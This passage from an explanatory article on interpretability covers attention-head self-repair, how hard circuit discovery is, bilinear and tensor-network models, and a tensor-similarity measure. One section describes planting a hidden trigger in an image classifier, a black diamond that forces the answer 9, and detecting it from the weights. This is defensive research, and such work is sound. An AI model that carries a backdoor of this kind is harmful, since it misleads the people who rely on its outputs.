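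Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices and train their search algorithm on sets of heads instead of single ones. Training on sets improved the results in all three models. But across 15 combinations of model and task, removing the heads their method ranked highest disrupted the task about as much as removing those ranked highest by exact patching of single heads (scores of 0.65 and 0.64). Holding all eligible downstream heads fixed made the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Interactions as strong as those between name movers and their backups may therefore be unusual, at least among the heads that matter most.

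In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text. They found that later components often compensated for part of the removed head's effect. This self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. They traced some of it to the final layer normalization and some to small groups of MLP neurons.

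*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses toy formulas to describe two ways self-repair could work. In the first, a later component always subtracts whatever an earlier one adds, so removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction. In the second, the later component does nothing until the earlier one fails, and then replaces it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence that some of the apparent repair after a head is removed comes from later heads following the same rule as before. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the correct answer's score and a later one subtracts half of that, for a total of 1. Removing the early head lowers the total by 1 instead of 2, because the later head then has nothing to subtract.

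They tested the idea in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts about whether a statement is true. They moved one or two important neurons in steps between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. If later components switched on only after a failure, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. Instead, 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

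If this holds more widely, self-repair needs no special mechanism, and an explanation could account for it by recording how strongly each component opposes earlier ones. The evidence so far comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activations. Ahmad and colleagues also found that layer normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so the mechanisms may differ between tasks.

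### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Because heads interact, finding the best circuit means comparing sets of heads, and there are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads from 144. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this problem are NP-hard or similarly difficult. If P ≠ NP, as is widely assumed but not proved, no algorithm can solve every case of them in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

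| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (complete for a class above NP) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that produces another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
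| A small set that overlaps every circuit able to reproduce the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, plus one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |

Most of these problems stay hard even if the network has few layers, and the hard ones in the table also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation. The problem in the last row is feasible because it requires much less. If one removes neurons in any order until the output changes, the set just before the change is a valid circuit, and the last neuron removed is one it can't do without. The other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind. That would help explain why the circuits it finds contain superfluous parts and vary with the settings.

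The proofs concern MLPs with single neurons as the parts. They are relevant to neuron-level circuits in the MLPs of transformers, but they don't directly show how hard it is to choose among 144 heads. They are also worst-case results, which show that any fast algorithm fails on some networks, but not that trained networks are among them. Training might produce structure that makes good circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For given inputs, the NP-complete problems can also be translated into logic puzzles for which good practical solvers exist. Researchers also may not need the smallest possible circuit.

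### New inputs

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. Because the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the milk, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, though they admit that someone could have thought of the example without it. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

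A circuit can score well on average while explaining individual prompts poorly. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 4, but the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. Scoring each prompt separately would reveal these errors, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a tiny discrepancy then looks very large when the model's own score is close to zero.

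Reproducing the model's mistakes is a harder test for a circuit, because a circuit that only solves the task will fail it. In the data for *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on about 99% of the prompts but explain none of its errors.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether circuits carry over to rewordings of the IOI sentences, such as passive constructions or a third person. With one fast automated method and 5% of the model's edges, none of the seven circuits scored above 0.40, on a scale where 1 matches the full model, even on the sentences used to find it. Because the circuits were poor, these results show little about whether good circuits transfer.

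### Other ablation methods

The test results also depend on what replaces the removed activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the procedure can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. They conclude that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices.

The framework of Ahmad and colleagues offers one reason. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the information about which statement the model received. Setting it to 0, a common way to "remove" a neuron, puts it four times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, so the model receives a strong signal for "false" instead of no signal.

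Another choice is whether to keep all the connections of a selected head or only those in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that keeping them all is the weaker test, since the head can then use connections that the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues used this weaker test on their circuit. When Conmy and colleagues kept only the circuit's connections, its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11. They used only one template, so the gap between 79% and the original 87% may also have other causes.

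Some findings hold when the method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach a model to add 1 to every sum. Removing a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, with averages or with outputs from ordinary sums. When an effect is that large, the choice of ablation method can make little difference.

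### Larger models

When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names. More recent studies have found task circuits in models with billions of parameters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports IOI circuits in Llama-3-8B. These circuits worked better when the search treated the same component at different token positions as separate parts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Searches with different random seeds and prompts found largely the same connections. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the top 20 parts of the circuit reduced its faithfulness score to 0.03, while control removals left it above 0.7.

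A circuit that a task depends on may not be specific to that task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuit for one task and measured the damage to others. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that one popular search method found disrupted four of five tasks about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But for three of the tasks, the average damage to other tasks was greater than the damage to the intended one. The method tended to pick the same heads for different tasks. An explanation of a whole model would have to describe both the circuits and how the shared heads behave differently in each.

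## A three-layer image classifier built as a tensor network

Path expansion breaks down at the nonlinear function inside an MLP, and the circuit for indirect objects keeps the MLPs running without explaining them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network in which every layer computes a polynomial. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed building MLPs this way so that researchers could analyse their weights with ordinary algebra. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues stacked three such layers to classify images of house numbers, and decomposed the stack as a whole instead of one layer at a time (*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, 2025).

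### Bilinear layers

Instead of passing one weighted sum through a nonlinear function, as an ordinary neuron does, a unit in a bilinear layer takes two weighted sums and multiplies them. Suppose the inputs are x and y, and the two sums are x + 2y and 2x + y. The output is

(x + 2y)(2x + y) = 2x² + 5xy + 2y²

Every output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form like this one, which means a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The weights fit into a square matrix with a row and a column for each input. Since xy and yx are the same product, we can split the 5 equally between the two entries for that pair, which makes the matrix symmetric:

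| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2.5 |
| y | 2.5 | 2 |

A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another along which the quadratic form breaks up into separate squares. Here they point along x + y and x − y:

2x² + 5xy + 2y² = 2.25(x + y)² − 0.25(x − y)²

The right-hand side has no cross term, so the two directions contribute independently. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strongly it contributes. Here the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, so the first direction is nine times as strong. Dropping the second changes the output for x = 1 and y = 0 from 2 to 2.25. With 256 inputs, each output has 256 eigenvectors, but if only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can ignore the rest with little effect on the output.

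Bilinear layers often receive one extra input that always equals 1. If one of a unit's two sums contains only this constant, the unit multiplies its other sum by a fixed number, which makes it linear. A bilinear layer can therefore act as a linear one wherever training favours that.

In an earlier example, a neuron produced 0 for either of two contributions alone and 0.4 for both together. Features also have joint effects in a bilinear layer, but only in pairs. The output for a + b is the output for a, plus the output for b, plus one term for the two together. A third feature adds its own term and two more pair terms, but no three-way term. In a standard MLP, as Sharkey points out, all the input features can interact at once, and their effects do not seem to separate this way. Sharkey used the pairwise structure of bilinear layers to extend path expansion to a one-layer transformer with a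 bilinear MLP, and left the formulas for deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

### What eigenvectors show in one layer

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they combined the layer's weights into one symmetric matrix that gives the digit's score, then converted its eigenvectors into images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

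This decomposition comes from the weights alone and is exact for any image if every eigenvector is kept. Pearce and colleagues also tested it on a puzzle with a known answer. They trained a bilinear model to decide whether an image resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector matched the handwritten 1. They did not solve the original puzzle, which used a network with a different architecture. They also used eigenvectors to construct faint patterns that made the digit classifier misread images as a chosen digit. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than shuffled versions did.

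The method needs an output direction to explain. In a one-layer classifier, the ten digit scores are natural choices. Pearce and colleagues also studied a six-layer language model, where the useful outputs of a middle layer depend on what later layers use. They took output directions from sparse autoencoders, so the choice of directions depended on the training data. In one hand-picked case, two eigenvectors captured much of how a layer reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not". Their combined activation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The eigenvectors explain how one layer computes a feature, but they don't show whether later layers use it.

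### Polynomials of degree 2^L

Stacking bilinear layers makes the algebra much larger. If a second layer squares the output of the earlier example, the result is

(2x² + 5xy + 2y²)² = 4x⁴ + 20x³y + 33x²y² + 20xy³ + 4y⁴

A third layer can square this again and reach degree 8. In general, L layers give polynomials of degree up to 2^L, and the constant input lets them include terms of every lower degree.

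Three bilinear layers of width 256 allow about 5 × 10^14 distinct monomials (products of inputs, such as x³y) for each output. The layers have only about 395,000 weights, so the monomials' coefficients can't all vary independently. In the small example, the three numbers 2, 5 and 2 determine all five coefficients of the fourth-degree polynomial. The weights describe the polynomial compactly, but they don't show which inputs matter together. Eigenvectors don't show this directly either, because a polynomial of degree 8 has no single symmetric matrix to break into squares.

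### A tree of small tensors

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a bilinear layer corresponds to a tensor with three, one for the output and one for each of the two inputs it multiplies. A three-layer stack corresponds to a tensor with nine indices, one for the output and eight for copies of the input. With 256 inputs and a constant, this tensor would have about 1.9 × 10^19 entries for each output. There are fewer distinct monomials than entries because the tensor has a separate entry for each ordering of the same factors.

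We don't need to write out the full tensor, because we can represent it as a tree of seven small ones. Each layer multiplies two readings of its input, so one copy of layer three connects to two copies of layer two, which connect to four copies of layer one, which receive eight copies of the input. All the copies of a layer are identical, so a computer stores only three tensors. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that the number of indices of the full tensor grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of stored weights grows only linearly.

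A tensor network is a set of small tensors joined along shared indices, and one with this shape is called a tree tensor network. Dooms and colleagues call their version a χ-net (pronounced "chi-net"). It runs from input to output like any other neural network, and the tree is another way to write the same calculation.

The tree is no more compact than an ordinary network, but it lets researchers compute exact properties of the huge tensor from the small ones. In the example, the two sums have weights (1, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying each number in the first pair by each number in the second gives 2, 1, 4 and 2, whose squares add up to 25. We can get the same total without the list by adding up the squares in each pair and multiplying the results, which gives (1² + 2²)(2² + 1²) = 5 × 5 = 25. If a second layer squares the output, the list grows to 16 numbers, and the sum of their squares is 25²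 = 625. A third squaring gives 256 numbers and a sum of 625² = 390,625. Each added layer squares the length of the list, but the shorter method needs only one more multiplication.

For a layer with many units, we also need the overlap between every pair of units, because they may respond to similar combinations of inputs. A Gram matrix is a table of these overlaps, each measured by a dot product. For 256 units, it is 256 by 256, however many layers lie below. A computer can calculate each layer's Gram matrix from that layer's weights and the previous layer's Gram matrix, working through the network one layer at a time. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this recursion to measure how similar two whole networks are.

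The size of the tensor depends partly on how the network arranges its multiplications, not only on the function it computes. One network might compute x²y² as (x × x)(y × y), and another as (x × y)(x × y). Even after we make each layer's matrices symmetric, the tensor's squared entries add up to 0.5 for the first network and 0.25 for the second. Removing such differences would require averaging over every order of the inputs to the whole tree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that this would mean writing out the full tensor, so they make only the individual layers symmetric.

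### Orthogonalise, diagonalise and truncate

A single layer's weights don't reliably show what matters, because scale can be moved from one layer to another. If we multiply a unit's output by 10 and divide every weight applied to it in the next layer by 10, the unit looks more important in its own layer, but the network computes the same thing. We can also mix several units together in one layer and undo the mixing in the next. Dooms and colleagues' algorithm, called ODT after its three steps, uses this freedom to put the whole network into a standard form.

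1. Orthogonalisation runs from input to output. It splits each layer into two factors. In the first, the units' weight patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they do not overlap. The second is a square matrix that holds the original sizes and overlaps. The algorithm keeps the first factor in place and multiplies the second into both inputs of the next layer. After the last bilinear layer, all this information ends up in the matrix that computes the digit scores.
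2. Diagonalisation runs from output to input. It starts with the Gram matrix of the final scores and works back one layer at a time. At each connection between layers, the resulting Gram matrix measures how much each direction contributes to the full tensor. The eigenvectors become the new directions, and the eigenvalues rank them. All the copies of a layer are identical, so one calculation per layer is enough.
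3. Truncation keeps the highest-ranked directions at each connection and drops the rest. The algorithm then multiplies the change into the layers on either side, which leaves a smaller network of the same kind.

The first two steps make the ranking take account of every layer, without changing the network's output on any input. Suppose layer one multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and layer two multiplies the results by 0.01 and 10. The first input seems a hundred times as important if we look only at layer one, which is the mistake that the pair (10, 0.1) illustrated in the opening section. Orthogonalisation moves the 10 and the 0.1 into layer two, where the combined weights are 0.1 and 1, and diagonalisation then ranks the second input higher.

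The calculation takes time proportional to L × h⁴, where L is the number of layers and h is their width. Doubling the depth doubles the time, but doubling the width multiplies it by 16. Memory grows with h³, and Dooms and colleagues expect it to be the main constraint in wide models. The three-index tensor for one layer has about 17 million entries at a width of 256 and would have about 69 billion at a width of 4,096.

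The method depends on the network being a tree. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that the decomposition used to choose such standard directions works only in tensor networks without loops.

If truncation discards at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the squared size at each connection, the truncated tensor is guaranteed to differ from the original by at most a fraction ε of the original's size. The denominator is the number of connections in the tree, including copies, which is 15 for L = 3 layers. Discarding up to about 0.07% of the squared size at each connection therefore keeps the difference within 10%.

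Dooms and colleagues have not derived a guarantee about the prediction loss from this. The size of the tensor weights every combination of inputs equally, including ones that never occur in photographs, so a large change to the tensor could be harmless, while a small one could matter a great deal if it affects patterns in real images. They describe using the data in the decomposition as ongoing work.

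### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale and added random noise during training. An embedding matrix turns the pixels into 256 numbers, three bilinear layers process these, and a final matrix gives a score for each of the ten digits. The network classified about 85% of the test images correctly, compared with 23% for a linear model.

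They also trained ordinary networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero, and compared the two types at several depths:

| Bilinear or ReLU layers | Accuracy of χ-net | Accuracy of ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Two | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Three | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Four | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points worse than the ReLU networks at every depth. Dooms and colleagues describe this as near parity, although a ReLU network with one layer did slightly better than a χ-net with three. They also found that ReLU networks sometimes kept improving with more passes through the data when χ-nets did not.

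Truncation removed about 70% of the dimensions between layers without reducing accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only slightly. If the cuts were spread evenly, each connection would keep about 77 of its 256 directions in the first case and 26 in the second. The prediction loss also dipped at around 90% removal. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the network has a core that generalises along with many spurious correlations, and that removing only some of these correlations does more harm than removing them all.

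To test whether the whole-network view was necessary, they also analysed each layer separately with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to rank the directions in a matrix. They summarised both rankings by effective dimension, which is ten for ten equally strong directions but only slightly more than one for one strong direction and nine very weak ones.

| Connection | Layers decomposed singly | Whole network decomposed |
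|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to digit scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The last row shows the problem with the separate decompositions most clearly. The final matrix turns 256 numbers into ten scores, so at most ten independent directions at that connection can affect the answer. Yet layer three produces output in about 229 directions of comparable strength. Someone who studied layer three alone could not tell that the final matrix discards most of this output. The same thing happens less visibly in earlier layers, where a direction may be strong in one layer's weights but have almost no effect after the layers that follow.

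The figures for the whole network overstate the simplification because the constant input dominates the effective dimension. When Dooms and colleagues left that input out, they got a value of about 14 for every layer, which they think reflects the complexity of the images. That is still far below the values for layers decomposed separately, but the difference in the first row shrinks from a factor of 40 to a factor of 6.

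The truncation results suggest that the network needs more than 14 directions to keep its full accuracy. Most of the tensor's size lies in a few directions, but some of the smaller ones help to classify images, so global size is an imperfect measure of importance, though a better one than local size. The comparison also covers only two ways of ranking directions in the weights. It does not show that features learned from activations would miss the same structure, since those features are at least learned from the directions that real images use.

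### Two nearly linear layers

Diagonalisation let Dooms and colleagues display what the layers compute. The most important directions in the embedding look like edge detectors and rough outlines of digits. In layers one and two, products with the constant account for about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Those products are linear, so these layers mostly add up small groups of the patterns below them. Layer three is denser and does much of the multiplication.

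This made it possible to trace features back to pixels:

1. Combine layer three with the matrix for the digit scores, which gives one symmetric matrix per digit.
2. Compute its eigenvectors, as Pearce and colleagues did for single layers.
3. Carry each eigenvector back through layers two and one as if both were linear, and then through the embedding.

The strongest eigenvectors are recognisable images of the digits. The next strongest often correspond to single strokes, and the negative ones to strokes that would turn the digit into another. For example, the negative eigenvectors of 5 include a stroke that closes its upper part and makes it look like a 9.

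These images are approximate. The decomposition into directions is exact until truncation, but carrying an eigenvector back as if the lower layers were linear ignores their remaining products. Those products make up about a tenth of the interaction matrices by size, but we can't infer from this how much they affect the answers. We could find out by deleting them and measuring the accuracy again.

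Explaining a single prediction can still take many features. Dooms and colleagues examined an image of a 3 that looked somewhat like a 9. The strongest positive feature was for 9, but many weaker negative features lowered the score for 9 enough to leave 3 slightly ahead. Someone looking only at the top few features would have predicted the wrong digit.

The near-linearity also limits what we can learn about depth from this experiment. A stack of three bilinear layers can reach degree 8, but if the first two are linear, the whole network is quadratic. A quadratic in 256 inputs has about 33,000 possible terms instead of 5 × 10^14, and a single bilinear layer could compute it. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since one layer reached 83.8% and two more added only 1.6 points. The algorithm showed that this network was much simpler than its architecture allowed, which the separate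 decompositions had not revealed. But it was not tested here on a network in which the multiplication in all three layers mattered.

If the lower layers multiplied many features, the same tracing procedure would fail, because an eigenvector in layer three would correspond to a polynomial in the pixels, which no single image could represent. A reader could still list the important directions at each connection, but would have to work out how they combine over several layers. Dooms and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect that deeper models "may involve complex multilayer interactions", which will be harder to interpret comprehensively.

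### Deeper networks

The running time of ODT grows only in proportion to depth, so a computer could apply it to a much deeper stack of the same width. The guarantee on truncation weakens faster. With twelve layers, the tree has 8,191 connections instead of 15, and truncation can discard only about 0.0001% at each if the tensor is to stay within 10% of the original. A researcher who relied on this guarantee alone could therefore remove very little from a deep network. The real error may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, since the house-number network kept its accuracy after heavy truncation.

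Tests published since then have used only shallow networks or single layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the Gram recursion to one-layer image classifiers and to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. They could detect when training changed what a network computes, including when it added a hidden trigger that made an image classifier answer "9". They acknowledge doing less to show which internal components caused the change.

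*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies quadratic features to the activations of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, but treats each layer separately. Autoencoders with different sparsity settings found nearly the same overall subspace, with more than 90% agreement at similar settings, but their individual features agreed only 15 to 50%. The same subspace can therefore be divided into features in more than one way. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024), which came before the χ-net, extended the eigenvector method to convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and used it on an agent that solves mazes. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability as the least developed use of tensor methods apart from tokenization.

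A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) notes that the alternative of sorting a deep polynomial by degree would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the units of explanation, because layers are a choice made by the network's designer and the natural parts of a computation may be smaller than a layer or spread over several. They propose searching for a rewritten network that computes the same function from simpler parts, with a penalty for both complicated parts and complicated connections between them.

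Gauderis and colleagues base their optimism on a theorem that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently can be built from a manageable number of parts, each depending on only a few variables. The theorem does not show that a trained network is arranged this way, that anyone could find the arrangement by examining its weights, or that people would understand the parts. They treat the last of these as a separate conjecture, and they say the evidence that tensor networks can make the search for such an arrangement practical is early.

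## Language transformers rewritten as tensor networks

The house-number classifier has no attention heads. To extend its algebra to language, researchers also have to make attention polynomial. Softmax is not polynomial, because it exponentiates every score and then divides by the total. Researchers can't convert an existing model exactly, so they have to train a new one with bilinear layers in place of the MLPs and a different formula for the attention weights.

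### Attention without softmax

A standard head computes one score for each pair of positions, the dot product of a query and a key. A head with bilinear attention has two sets of queries and keys, so it computes two scores for each pair and multiplies them to get the attention weight. Scores of 2 and 3 give a weight of 6. Unlike softmax weights, which are always positive, these weights can also be negative. Scores of −2 and 3 give −6, and the head then subtracts what it would have copied from that position if the weight were positive.

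The query and the key are each linear in the residual stream, so one score has degree 2 and the attention weight, which is the product of two scores, has degree 4. The head multiplies this weight by the value it copies, which is also linear, so the output has degree 5.

Elhage and colleagues had to freeze the attention patterns to expand a transformer into paths. With bilinear attention, the patterns are part of the polynomial, so one expansion covers Q-, K- and V-composition together, but it has many more terms. In the earlier two-layer example, a second-layer head reads from 13 sources. A bilinear head reads from them five times (for two queries, two keys and a value), so its output expands into 13^5, or 371,293, terms. The polynomial's degree also multiplies with depth, reaching 25 after two attention layers and 10^12 after 12 full transformer layers, each with attention and a bilinear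 MLP.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs measured how much the change hurts performance by training four language models of about 500 million parameters. The models combined softmax or bilinear attention with bilinear layers or SwiGLU, a common type of MLP that differs from a bilinear layer by one extra nonlinear function. The model with both bilinear parts needed about 4% more training data than the standard one to reach the same loss, and nearly all of that increase came from the bilinear attention.

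That figure is uncertain, and Riggs's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Bilinear attention also had an advantage in the comparison because it added about 10% more parameters. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to a training recipe tuned for softmax at that size. Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so a small part of the tested model was not a tensor network. Nobody has reported how the performance gap changes with scale, and Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy such a model at the frontier if it were around 50% worse.

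On long texts, bilinear attention can take less computation than softmax attention. The product of two dot products equals a single dot product between longer vectors, one built from the two queries and the other from the two keys. A head can therefore keep a running total of what earlier positions contribute, instead of comparing the current position with each of them. Computation then grows linearly with text length instead of quadratically, but it also grows with the cube of the head's width. For a head with 128 dimensions, the saving begins at about 128², or 16,384, tokens. On texts longer than that, however, the head can represent a smaller variety of attention patterns.

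### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use these models to answer a narrower question than how a network works: whether two networks compute the same function. Their measure, tensor similarity, extends cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A and B are the full tensors of the two networks, and M sets how much each combination of inputs counts, in the lengths below the line as well as in the product above it. They choose M so that the top of the fraction equals the average dot product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Writing E for that average, we get

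sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[A(x)·A(x)] × E[B(x)·B(x)])

Calculating the similarity doesn't require drawing random inputs, because averages of products of Gaussian numbers have known values. Suppose one network computes x² and another computes y². The average of x²y² is 1, and the averages of x⁴ and y⁴ are both 3, so the similarity is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. It is positive because the outputs are never negative. The similarity between x² and 5x² is 1, and between x² and −x² it is −1.

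A score of 1 guarantees that the two networks' outputs are the same on every possible input, apart from a fixed positive factor. For a classifier, the factor changes how confident the network is but not which class it picks. Testing the networks on a sample of inputs can't guarantee that they match on every input. The guarantee holds however differently the two networks arrange or scale their units.

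The calculation works through both networks one layer at a time, with the same kind of recursion that Dooms and colleagues used, except that each table holds the overlaps between one network's units and the other's. A score of 1 proves that two deep networks match, but a lower score does not prove that they differ, because the calculation makes only the individual layers symmetric. For example, the earlier pair of networks compute x²y² in different ways. The first layer of one computes x² and y², while the first layer of the other computes xy, and these have no overlap as symmetric tensors. Without the Gaussian averaging, the layer-by-layer calculation therefore gives the two networks a similarity of 0, even though their outputs always agree.

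Gaussian inputs also don't resemble photographs or text, so two language models could score low because they differ on inputs that no one would type. Someone looking for hidden behaviour would want to include such inputs, but someone studying ordinary use could choose an M based on real data.

To check how much the choice matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. Tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs for eight of the nine. The exception, at 0.61, was a distribution in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights did not affect the answers but still counted toward tensor similarity.

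### Detecting a backdoor and tracking training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on images of house numbers. They then added a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images, labelled those images 9, and continued training. The network then classified 96% of the images with a diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

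They compared saved versions of the network from before and after the change. The separation in the table is the average similarity between versions on the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between versions on opposite sides. A higher separation means the measure shows the change more clearly.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
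| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The measure in the last row requires knowing the trigger, while tensor similarity needs no images. An investigator would not need to know in advance that 9 was the target, since they could easily compute the similarity for each of the ten digits and see which changed most. Comparing the raw weights also gave some warning, partly because both versions came from a single training run and their units were still in the same order. If two networks were trained separately, we would learn very little from comparing their raw weights.

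The test needs an earlier, trusted version for comparison. It also shows only that the function changed, which can happen through ordinary further training. A second experiment helps distinguish ordinary training from other causes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a similar network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, continued training on all ten as a control, and then removed 9 and later restored it. For the score for 9, the versions after the removal resembled those from before the network had seen a 9, and neither group had any similarity to the versions trained on 9. The control stage caused no such shift.

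The difference between two tensors is also a tensor, so it can be compared with a network too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took a second network, trained from a different random starting point, and calculated the change in its tensor from before it learned 9 to after. The first network's similarity to this change rose when the first network learned 9, fell when it forgot 9, and recovered when it relearned 9. A change found in one network can therefore be recognised in another, which is impossible with raw weights because their order is arbitrary.

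All of these networks had one layer, as did a network trained to add numbers modulo 113. The only deeper network was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It had 2.9 million parameters and trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Across 101 saved versions of this model, the other measures mostly separated the earliest versions from the rest, while tensor similarity divided training into several periods with sharp transitions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not work out what the model learned at each transition.

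The addition network first memorised its training examples and later began to answer new ones correctly. Its similarity scores kept shifting well after that, which showed when the network was changing but not why. To explain the shift, the researchers drew on earlier work that had reverse-engineered this task and found that networks solve it by combining waves of a few frequencies. They plotted these frequencies and found that they settled only near the end of training.

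Comparing two networks exactly does not explain either of them. A network has a similarity of 1 with itself whether or not anyone understands it. The measure becomes useful for explanation when someone has a candidate explanation, such as a simpler network that is supposed to do the same thing, because it can check the candidate on all inputs at once. This checks only the function the network computes, so an explanation that gets the steps wrong could still pass. Comparing matching parts of the two networks would be a stricter test, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest applying the measure to single paths through a transformer.

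### Attempts to reverse-engineer these models

Riggs, a co-author of the similarity work, wrote after it appeared in May 2026 that tensor networks were still very hard to reverse-engineer, both on a language task and even on some toy algorithmic tasks. Riggs could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. The weights of these models describe every interaction exactly, and there is no softmax or ReLU to prevent algebraic analysis. If the models are still hard to explain without these common obstacles, then nonlinear functions that resist algebra were only part of the problem.

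The decomposition used on the house-number classifier reduces the number of directions between layers but leaves them densely connected, so a later feature depends a little on almost every earlier one. Rotating the directions could make the connections sparser, but only to a limited extent, because the method requires the directions to be at right angles to one another.

A more basic difficulty is knowing what to search for. *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* notes that tensor networks let researchers define any computation, but that "we don't yet know how to define" simplicity, features or circuits. An algorithm can find the simplest description of a network only after someone has specified what counts as simple.

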